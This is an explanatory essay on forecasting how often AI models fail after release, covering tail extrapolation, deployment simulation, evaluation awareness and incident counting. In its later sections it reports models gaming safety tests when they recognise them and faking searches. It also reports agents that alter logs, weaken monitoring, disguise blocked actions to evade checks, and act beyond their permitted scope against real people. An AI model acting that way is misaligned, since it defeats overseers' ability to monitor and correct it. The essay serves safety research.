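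As an invented example, suppose 5% of a group of borrowers default at the lowest interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the actual default rate. A model trained on borrowers at the lowest rate predicts 5%. The bank raises their interest, and 7.5% default. The bank retrains the model, which now predicts 7.5%, and the default rate rises to 8.75%. After more rounds, the prediction settles at 10% and matches the actual default rate, but twice as many people default as at the lowest interest rate. If each predicted point added more than one point of defaults, the predictions would keep rising with each round.

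Perdomo and colleagues replace the ordinary expected loss with one that includes this feedback:

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\big].$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss and $D(\theta)$ is the distribution of cases that results from using a model with parameters $\theta$. In the usual formula, the distribution is the same whichever model the bank chooses. They proved that repeated retraining settles if the loss has a suitable bowl-like shape and small changes to the model have only small effects on people. Without these conditions it may never settle, and the losses used to train neural networks generally don't have that shape. Even when retraining no longer changes the model, a different model might have a lower loss on the cases that its own use would produce.

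*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a review of later work, distinguishes two ways for a model to become more accurate: learning, or finding patterns that already exist, and steering, or changing people's behaviour so that it is easier to predict. Either can lower the error rate measured after deployment, so a lower rate doesn't show that borrowers are better off.

The bank's model can also alter who applies. If careful borrowers find cheaper loans at another bank, the remaining applicants will be riskier than those in the test set. Some applicants will learn which answers on the form lead to a better rate. Spammers deliberately look for wordings that get past the filter, and one that does so once in a million test emails becomes common as soon as a spammer finds it and sends it to everyone. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such attacks fit the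 same framework, because the inputs change in response to the model. An agent can also reach unfamiliar situations through its own earlier mistakes. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use.

### Inputs that nobody listed

Developers of a narrow system can reduce these problems by listing the conditions it must handle and testing each one. A factory's digit reader might face three cameras, two kinds of lighting and a known set of printed labels. But a chatbot's users can ask for almost anything, and next year they will ask about software and events that don't exist yet. The number of combinations alone makes a full list impossible, since thirty yes-or-no features of a request, such as whether it includes a table or mentions a child, give more than a billion.

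A model can do well on some unfamiliar inputs and still do poorly on others. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) gave language models a little extra training on judging whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven other datasets for the same task. One model, OPT 30B, scored 96.1% on new examples from the training source, 86.0% on a second dataset and 49.7% on a third, where guessing would score 50%. Every model did poorly on at least one dataset, but there was no dataset on which they all did poorly.

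The researchers also checked whether models that did better on one unfamiliar dataset than their scores on the familiar one predicted would also do better than predicted on another. Sometimes they did, but sometimes they tended to do worse, and the same pair of datasets could give opposite results for different models. The study covers a single task, and its accuracies are out of date because the models are far behind current ones. Still, the results are a reason not to treat a few tests on unfamiliar data as a sample of all possible shifts.

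For entirely new inputs, even the distinction between changed inputs and changed answers becomes unclear. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift (changed answers) is ill-defined when new inputs lie outside the range of the old ones. If nobody has asked a certain kind of question before, there are no earlier answers to compare with the present ones.

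A developer can roughly estimate how often new kinds of request will arrive, using the counting argument that Kalai and colleagues applied to rare facts. If a log of 10,000 requests contains 100 kinds that occur exactly once, about 1% of future requests will be of kinds missing from the log, even if the source of requests doesn't change. A test set drawn from that log contains none of these missing kinds, so it gives no direct evidence of how often the model will get them wrong. The estimate also depends on how finely the developer sorts requests. Few refund requests will be new if they all count as one kind, but new kinds will keep arriving for as long as people use the system if the categories are as specific as a refund in two currencies for a half-used ticket.

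## Can failure rates in deployment be forecast before release?

If a developer tests a new model on 1,000 requests and sees no failures, the rule of three implies that the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or three million failures in a billion requests. Two recent methods get more information from testing. One measures how likely each test request is to cause a failure, then extrapolates the pattern to much larger numbers of requests. The other has the new model continue conversations that people had with an older one and counts how often it misbehaves.

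### Measuring near misses

Because a language model picks its words partly at random, a request that gets a safe reply today may get a harmful one tomorrow. A test that takes one reply per request will usually record a pass whether the chance of a harmful reply was one in fifty or one in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure that chance directly. They call it the request's elicitation probability:

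$$p(x) = \Pr[\text{the reply to request } x \text{ shows the behaviour}].$$

A tester can estimate how often a model will fail on a given request by having it answer that request hundreds of times and counting the bad replies. If only one exact reply matters, the tester can calculate its probability with less compute. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the tester can multiply the probabilities of the tokens in that reply without generating any text.

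Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton had studied a narrower version of the problem in 2024. They estimated how often a model's most likely next token would be one particular token, across artificially generated prompts. Jones and colleagues wanted to forecast broader kinds of behaviour.

Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let $Q_p(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one request in $n$ exceeds. A test of 1,000 requests should contain about one above $Q_p(1{,}000)$, so it gives a rough estimate of that value. A developer expecting a million requests needs $Q_p(1{,}000{,}000)$, which is far higher than any elicitation probability in the test.

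### Extending a line from ten points

The forecast relies on a change of scale that makes the pattern among the highest probabilities roughly a straight line. Each elicitation probability becomes a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

which rises as $p$ rises. With natural logarithms, a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a score of −2.22, 1 in 1,000 has −1.93 and 1 in 2 has 0.37.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, shows that the maximum of many independent draws tends towards one of three shapes under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the shape called the Gumbel distribution. The share of requests that score above $\psi$, written $S(\psi)$, then shrinks exponentially once $\psi$ is high enough, so its logarithm falls along a line:

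$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b,$$

with $a$ negative. The tester finds $a$ and $b$ by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test. If $Q$ is the score that one request in $n$ exceeds, then $S(Q) = 1/n$, and

$$\log\frac{1}{n} = aQ + b \quad\Rightarrow\quad -\log n = aQ + b \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}.$$

Reversing the change of scale gives the forecast probability, $Q_p(n) = e^{-e^{-Q}}$.

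As an invented example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests the fitted line puts one request in 100 above a probability of 0.01% and one in 1,000 above 0.1%. Then $a$ is about −8.0 and $b$ about −22.4, and the line gives these forecasts:

| Number of requests | Probability that one request in that number exceeds |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
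| 1,000,000 | 5.4% |

With one reply per request, the same test would probably have found no failures at all. (The last step of the derivation in the paper has $\log n - b$ where the algebra gives $\log n + b$, apparently a slip. In this example the printed version would put the figure for 100,000 requests at about 99%.)

A developer can also give each request its own probability of failure and use the forecast to estimate the chance of at least one failure across all requests. Jones and colleagues found that this chance can be high even when no single request is likely to cause a failure, because many small probabilities add up.

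### How accurate the extrapolations were

The main experiments forecast how often people could get dangerous chemical or biological information out of a model. A second model wrote 100,000 requests for each of 19 topics. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, the researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of these requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then measured the true value.

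The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is.

Some forecasts were far off. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% must typically have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000. These errors may not matter much, because many of the probabilities were so small. A forecast of one in ten billion for a request whose true probability is one in a million is wrong by a factor of 10,000, but the request is very unlikely to cause a failure in either case. Increasing the test from 100 requests to 1,000 made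 the typical error about five times smaller.

Most of these experiments used the measure that takes less compute, the probability of one exact reply. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers generated at least 100 replies to each request and counted those that contained a key piece of information. They correctly forecast 75% of the time whether the worst request would have more than a 50% chance of succeeding.

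The method also worked for failures that nobody was trying to cause. The researchers wrote 100,000 sets of instructions, of the kind that might prepare a model for work in sales or medicine, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. When none of the test instructions had made the model favour the bad answer, the forecast probabilities were off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for forecasts from the bell curve. A model's multiple-choice answers may be a poor guide to what it does when it can act.

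All these forecasts assume that requests in deployment come from the same distribution as the test requests. This was true by design in the experiments, but real attackers change their requests when the first ones fail. The largest forecasts also extrapolated to less than a thousand times as many requests as the test, whereas forecasting from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones means extrapolating by a factor of a million.

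Extrapolating a straight line also can't predict failures whose cause is missing from the test. If one request in ten million contains a phrase that always makes the model fail, the ten highest scores among 1,000 ordinary requests carry no information about that failure. Tail extrapolation works best when the probability of failure varies gradually across requests, so that an ordinary test includes near misses.

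### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to make test requests more realistic by taking them from its users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the method, called deployment simulation, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They choose a random user message from past conversations with an older model, delete everything after it and have the new model write the next reply. A grader, GPT-5 Thinking, checks the reply for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given misbehaviour is the forecast of its rate after release. Once the new model is in use, the same grader checks a sample of its real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

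The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content or harmful treatment of users, such as hate speech or encouraging a delusion. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty or evasion, such as inventing the result of a search. The data came from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. They used only conversations from people who had allowed it, and left out business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the rates may not hold for those.

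The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before its release in March 2026. After the release, they improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

### What the replays predicted

A developer deciding whether to release a model may first want to know whether each kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among the harmful-content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the existing tests did so in 7 of 13 (54%).

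Three of the existing tests' six wrong predictions concerned extremist content. Both the old and the new model passed every prompt in that category, so the tests predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation still did better, with 9 out of 10 predictions correct compared with 7 out of 10 for the existing tests, but the sample is very small.

The forecast rates were usually close to the actual rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if a misbehaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15.

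A much simpler forecast was just as good overall, though. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the assumption that each misbehaviour would be as common as it had been with GPT-5.2. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but no better on average across all 20. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Its accuracy on the larger changes is encouraging, because developers most need to know about those. But nobody knows before release which categories will change that much, so a developer can't choose the better method for each one.

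The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The rate for GPT-5.2 had been 11.0, so the simulation had predicted a large fall when there was in fact a large rise. Luck can't explain an error this large, because in 200,000 replies, roughly the number of GPT-5.2 conversations available, we would expect about 70 cases at the real rate and 3 or 4 at the predicted one.

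Calculator hacking also provided the only test of whether replays can reveal a new kind of misbehaviour. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated search of simulated replies found it in a retrospective check. The researchers know of no other important new misbehaviour in ChatGPT over the period, so the evidence is limited to one success, with a fairly common behaviour.

### Two sources of error

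A replay can go wrong because people ask the new model different things, or because the simulation differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated the two after GPT-5.4's release by also replaying conversations from its own users. Let $r_{5.2}$ be GPT-5.4's rate of some misbehaviour on replayed GPT-5.2 conversations, which was the forecast. Let $r_{5.4}$ be its rate on replayed GPT-5.4 conversations and $r$ its rate in real use. Then

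$$\frac{r_{5.2}}{r} = \frac{r_{5.2}}{r_{5.4}} \times \frac{r_{5.4}}{r}.$$

The first factor on the right measures the effect of different requests, because only the conversations change while the model and the simulation stay the same. The second factor measures how realistic the simulation is, because it compares simulated and real replies to the same kind of conversation. If one factor is 2 and the other is one half, the two errors cancel and the forecast looks perfect.

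The largest errors came mostly from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that they generated replies with different software from the real product's, and say they have since fixed this. This is encouraging, because a company can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what people will ask. But the four models were closely related and released within about seven months. Williams and colleagues warn that the results don't show how well the method would work if a new model were suddenly much more capable and people began asking much more of it.

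The grader is a third possible source of error, and this comparison can't reveal it. The same grader produces both the forecast and the later measurement, so if it always misses a certain kind of lie, that kind will be missing from both and the forecast will look accurate.

Simulation is hardest for agents. An agent repairing a program may make hundreds of tool calls, each depending on files and websites that have changed since the original conversation. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that date, a database of earlier tool results and read-only access to some services. They then had GPT-5.4 try to tell real runs from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time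 without these aids and 49.5% of the time with them, about the rate expected from guessing. The experiment used 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, so the result may not carry over to other kinds of work.

People outside OpenAI can't replay its private conversations, so the researchers tried 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with the private conversations to a factor of 2.44 with WildChat. Forecasts from WildChat were right about which of two models would misbehave more often in about 64% of cases, which is better than guessing but too unreliable for deciding on a release.

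### A failure once in ten million conversations

Replays, like any other sample, can easily miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing a case, while a service with a billion conversations a day would have about 100 cases a day. The developer would need to replay about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing one case before release, and the grader would have to recognise it.

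OpenAI puts the practical limit for measuring a known behaviour at about one in 200,000 messages, a much higher rate than one in ten million. Finding an unknown behaviour takes more cases. The researchers assumed that their search would catch any new misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. A misbehaviour has to occur about once in 35,000 replies for ten appearances to be reasonably certain.

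A developer can estimate the rates of rarer failures by replaying more of the conversations most likely to cause them, then correcting for the uneven sampling. Suppose the catastrophic failure occurs only in conversations about one subject, which make up one in 1,000 of the total. If it happens in one in 10,000 of those conversations, replaying about 30,000 of them gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The developer would then multiply the failure rate within that subject by 1/1,000 to get the overall rate. This works only if the developer has guessed the right subject. If a new ability makes the failure possible, old conversations may contain nothing that would trigger it, however the developer samples them.

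### Tests that a model recognises

Replayed conversations also have the advantage of not looking like tests. A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). Suppose a model fails 0.1% of the time when it takes a situation for a test and 1% of the time otherwise. If it recognises every test but also mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, its failure rate will be 0.1% in testing and about 0.96% in deployment.

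Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation came from a test or from real use. They searched the reasoning the model writes before answering for statements that someone was testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). They also searched for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how people oversee or score the model.

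| Source of the conversation | Classified as a test when asked | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Staged tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Staged tests for cheating | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The copy of GPT-5.2 classified 98.9% to 100% of the conversations in each group of traditional tests as tests. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations it misclassified came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

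Similar figures for replayed and real conversations are good evidence that replays avoid these clues. They don't rule out that a model could tell the two apart, since the question was whether a conversation looked like a test, and a replay of a real conversation naturally doesn't. A stronger model that knows the method might notice smaller differences, particularly in simulated tools.

Recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared the choices of six models in OpenAI's safety tests with their choices in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests, so the tests understated their safety. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially, in one direction when the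 stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction when it was false.

Other evidence suggests that tests can understate failure rates. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a staged task that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1 the same line made little difference (57% against 53%). The work took a few days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Together with the OpenAI results, it suggests that testers can't correct for evaluation awareness by always adjusting scores in the same direction.

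Evaluation awareness seems to be increasing. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes figures from Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, based partly on the model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, awareness of being tested appeared to shape a choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, the figures don't show whether awareness made those choices better or worse. Chinese models also went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months, according to Chow (2026) in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*.

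The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than AISI's researchers expected. A summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the figures. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

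The second finding matters for deployment simulation because the grader reads a model's written reasoning to detect dishonesty. One category, for example, covers claims that the model presents as true although its reasoning indicates otherwise. If a model can deceive someone without mentioning it in its written reasoning, the forecast rate of dishonesty and the rate measured after release may both be too low.

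### Counting failures after release

Measurement after release avoids some of these problems because the model is answering real requests in the real product. It also shows whether the forecast was right. OpenAI's researchers can report a rate, such as 35.2 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, because they know how many replies the graders checked. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists deployment simulation alongside fixed tests, monitoring of training and internal use, and audits in which people try to make a model misbehave.

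Tail extrapolation can continue after release. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among real requests, which would show how close a model has come to a failure that hasn't yet happened. The developer could refit the line as requests arrive and estimate how much longer the service can run at low risk. This would also reduce the problem of shift, because the data would include the newest requests.

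The public mostly learns about serious failures from incident reports. Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that by 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI has also reported that its agents tried to alter their own logs and weaken the monitoring of its internal work.

A count of 19 isn't a failure rate, because it doesn't come with the exposure. If the agents had carried out a million tasks, it would mean one published incident in about 53,000 tasks. If they had carried out a billion, it would be one in 53 million. To get the real rate, we would also need to know how many incidents somebody noticed and how many of those the company published:

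$$\text{failure rate} = \frac{\text{published incidents}}{\text{exposure} \times \text{share noticed} \times \text{share of those published}}.$$

Nineteen published incidents in ten million tasks is an apparent rate of about one in 530,000. If people noticed only half of the incidents and the company published half of those, there were actually 76, or about one in 130,000.

The share of failures that people notice is particularly uncertain. AISI built a monitor to detect models cheating in its tests and checked it against examples people had found by hand. AISI still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss cases.

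Exposure can also change between counts. If incidents double while use triples, the rate has fallen by a third. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber-security tests had acted against real people, and it paused its riskiest tests of this kind. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter controls it introduced before resuming most of its work. With fewer tests running, we would expect fewer incidents during the pause even if the models hadn't changed. Conversely, a company's count will rise if it starts looking harder for incidents or publishing more of them, even if its agents behave no worse.

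The AISI incident is unusual because the total number of runs is known. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. That is 21%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. But the model was attempting a hacking challenge with internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against cyber-attacks were off. The figure therefore doesn't estimate the failure rate for ordinary customers, who mostly ask for other things and have the safeguards on. Whatever the exact rate, the incident shows that the model would act against real targets under those conditions, which is enough to conclude that such a test should not have open internet access.

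## When is a low average error rate enough for safety?

A low average error rate is enough when each mistake does little harm and people can correct the cause in time. Counting failures after release protects people only if someone can act on the count before the harm becomes too great. If a translation app gets a menu wrong, its developers can fix the problem in next month's update, but they can't undo a fatal crash that way.

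### Low stakes and high stakes

Alignment researcher Paul Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. In such situations, only the system's average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. His *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) covers events so bad that we aren't willing to let them happen even once. There he judges a system by the probability of a catastrophe and the reward the system earns if there isn't one.

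The stakes depend on both the model and how people use it. The same translation model can be low-stakes for restaurant reviews and high-stakes for drug labels. Christiano's definition of low stakes also requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people, since either could stop people from correcting errors.

### Harm before the fix

Suppose a translation service handles $N$ messages a day, and an update makes it mistranslate an extra share $e$ of them. If each mistake costs $c$ and the engineers take $D$ days to notice and repair the fault, the total harm is about

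$$N \times e \times c \times D.$$

If a system handles a million messages a day and each mistake costs 10 cents, a fault that adds 0.5 percentage points to the error rate costs $500 a day. That comes to $1,500 if the fault is repaired in three days, and $45,000 if nobody notices it for 90 days. Cutting the repair time back to three days would help as much as making the fault thirty times rarer.

The result is different if hospitals use the service and one mistake in 10,000 leads to a fatal dose. At 5,000 mistakes a day, the fault then kills one person every two days on average. A quick repair prevents later deaths, but one or two people will probably have died by the third day.

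New faults keep appearing as the inputs change, so Christiano also considers the total over a long series of decisions. Let $\rho$ be the most that any one decision can cost, $k$ the number of decisions before retraining takes effect, and $T$ the total number of decisions. The goal is to fall short of a well-behaved system by a total of no more than about

$$\rho k \sqrt{T}.$$

If the service runs four times as long, this limit only doubles, so the average shortfall per decision halves. A shift in the inputs may cause a burst of mistakes, which ends when the model is retrained on the new inputs. The limit is useful only if $\rho k$, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

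Mathematicians have proved limits of this kind for bowl-shaped losses, which neural networks don't have. Christiano expects something similar to hold for networks, but that is a judgement rather than a proof. Retraining also needs a score that measures the harm. For example, if graders prefer fluent translations to accurate ones, more training will produce fluent mistranslations.

Small harms can also build up unnoticed. One recommended video hardly matters, but a year of them might change a person's opinions or sleep, and none of that would count as an error for a system trained on clicks. Christiano warns that even if every decision is low-stakes, things can get worse "in a thousand tiny pieces" that people don't understand. When harms build up this way, $D$ in the formula has no limit.

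### Adding up the chance of an irrecoverable failure

If one failure ends everything, there is no later performance to average it with. Suppose a system has a 0.01% chance of such a failure every day. Its chance of failing within ten years is

$$1-0.9999^{3650} \approx 31\%.$$

The chance of surviving a constant yearly risk shrinks towards zero over time. Eubanks (2008) points out in *Survival Strategies* that anything facing such a risk has no chance of lasting forever.

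Now suppose the daily hazard starts at 0.01% but halves every year. The hazards in the first year add up to 3.65%, those in the second to half as much, and so on, for a total of 7.3% over all future years. The chance of ever failing is then

$$1-e^{-0.073} \approx 7\%.$$

Eubanks measures total future risk in "years at risk". If each year's hazard is $b$ times the previous year's, an infinite future is as dangerous as $1/(1-b)$ years at the first year's level. If $b$ is one half, that is two years.

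The general rule follows from the formula for long tasks. The chance of surviving is the product of all the terms $(1-h_t)$, and for small hazards this is close to $e^{-\sum h_t}$. As long as no single hazard is 100%,

$$\prod_{t=1}^{\infty}(1-h_t) > 0 \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} h_t < \infty.$$

The hazards therefore have to fall fast enough for their sum to stay finite. Each row of this table starts with a first-year hazard of 3.65%.

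| Hazard in year $n$ | Failure within 10 years | Within 100 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 31% | 97% | 100% |
| First year's divided by $n$ | 10% | 17% | 100% |
| First year's divided by $n^2$ | 5.5% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Halved every year | 7.0% | 7.0% | 7.0% |

In the second row, the yearly hazard and its average both fall towards zero, but the system is still certain to fail eventually. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) makes the same distinction for learning algorithms. The usual goal is for the average shortfall per step to approach zero, which allows any number of serious mistakes if they become rare enough. Avoiding catastrophe requires keeping the total chance of one small.

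But "eventually" can be a very long time. With a constant hazard of one in a billion a year, the chance of failure within 1,000 years is only one in a million. If people will use a product for ten years, its safety depends on the hazard summed over those ten years. The sum over all future years matters mainly to people concerned with the survival of humanity.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who wants a permanent ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that controlling such a system would take a "perpetual safety machine" that never fails. He added, "I don't think that's a property of complex software systems." The finite-sum condition, which requires the yearly hazards to add up to a finite total, is a little less demanding, because a system that could fail in any year may still have a good chance of never failing.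 But someone who relies on this condition has to explain why the hazard would keep falling. Growing use makes that harder, because if the hazard per use halves every year while use doubles, the yearly hazard stays constant.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, apply the condition to civilisation as a whole, with a hazard that depends on the level of technology. In their model, stopping progress at a level with any positive hazard also makes catastrophe certain eventually. They show that the hazard could rise and then fall as societies grow richer and spend more on safety. This result assumes a planner who weighs safety against consumption sensibly, so it shows how the hazard summed over time could be finite, but not that the world is on that path.

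### Learning without making the mistake

People usually reduce hazards by learning from failures, which is impossible if the first failure leaves no chance to try again. According to *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), nearly all learning theory assumes this problem away. Some theories reset the agent at intervals. Others assume that it can always get from any situation to any other. A third group compares the agent only with what was still possible after its earlier mistakes, so an agent that has caused a catastrophe counts as successful if it then does the best it still can.

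Without such an assumption, an agent that learns only by trying things can't be guaranteed to avoid disaster. If one of two untried actions leads to permanent success and the other to permanent disaster, the agent can't tell from experience which is which. Plaut and colleagues let the agent ask a mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations, and assume that the mentor's advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Even then, in the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of acting is simple enough that an agent could learn it if mistakes were harmless, the agent can become nearly as safe as the mentor while asking less and less often.

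The guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complicated. In the 2025 version, where the agent also has to earn reward, the limit on its total shortfall grows with the number of steps $T$ roughly as

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)},$$

where $n$ is the number of features that describe a situation. With ten features, halving the limit on the average shortfall takes about four million times as many steps. Real agents might learn much faster than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't promise it.

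### The argument for correcting problems as they appear

Companies that release AI systems in stages are trying to keep $N$ and $D$ small. OpenAI explained its reasoning in a 2025 statement, quoted in the blogger Zvi's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. OpenAI used to think of human-level AI as a sudden jump, but now expects a series of gradually more useful systems and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to "learn from the current system".

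*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) gives a recent example. OpenAI gave some of its staff a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model did things that the existing tests hadn't revealed, including getting around restrictions on its access to the outside world. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

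Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left AI safety work because current methods seemed sufficient, argues in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". Garriga-Alonso reasons that new models are expensive, improve slowly during training and have so far followed a smooth trend, so no single model will suddenly be able to overpower everyone else. If that is right, each failure will be small enough to learn from.

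Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a similar plan for AI systems about as capable as human experts. Developers would check a model for misalignment in half a dozen or so largely independent ways. If they found a warning sign in any check, they would look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. They would also keep monitoring the model after release.

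The essay acknowledges that repeating this loop of training and checking selects for models that can pass the checks. Suppose half of all training attempts produce a sound model, and a flawed one has a 1% chance of passing every check. A developer will need about two attempts, and the model that passes has only a 1% chance of being flawed. If only one attempt in 100 produces a sound model, the developer will need about 50 attempts, and the model that passes is about as likely to be flawed as sound. The checks are equally good in both cases, so a long run of failed attempts is a reason to distrust the model that eventually passes.

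A staged release can miss rare failures, just as a small test can. Such a failure will probably first appear when the system has many more users, and the damage will depend on how harmful each failure is and how quickly someone can prevent more of them.

### Failures that prevent their own correction

Switching a model off doesn't always reverse what it has done. In one of OpenAI's incidents, the model published its solution to a public contest although it had been told to share the result only inside the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it. This did little harm, but a password or a weapon design would have spread the same way.

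The means of correction can also fail. In *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, describes Viking 1, a NASA Mars lander designed to receive software updates by radio. In November 1982, its engineers sent an update to help with its ageing battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive a repair, and NASA never regained contact.

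An AI company is in a better position than NASA was, because it can keep the old version of a model and switch back. The comparison with NASA is more relevant to a system that could stop people from switching back. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler says that a really intelligent system with some influence on the world could probably cause irrecoverable catastrophes "in small numbers of actions". An average error rate might then never be informative, because no one could respond after the first few harmful actions.

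An agent could also delay correction by hiding what it does. In another OpenAI incident, a model disguised a blocked action so that an automatic check wouldn't recognise it. The model wrote in its reasoning that it was getting around the check, which made the incident easier to understand. Developers can't count on such disclosure if, as AISI reports, models are becoming harder to monitor. And because copies of a model share the same flaws, they could all fail before anyone has corrected the first failure.

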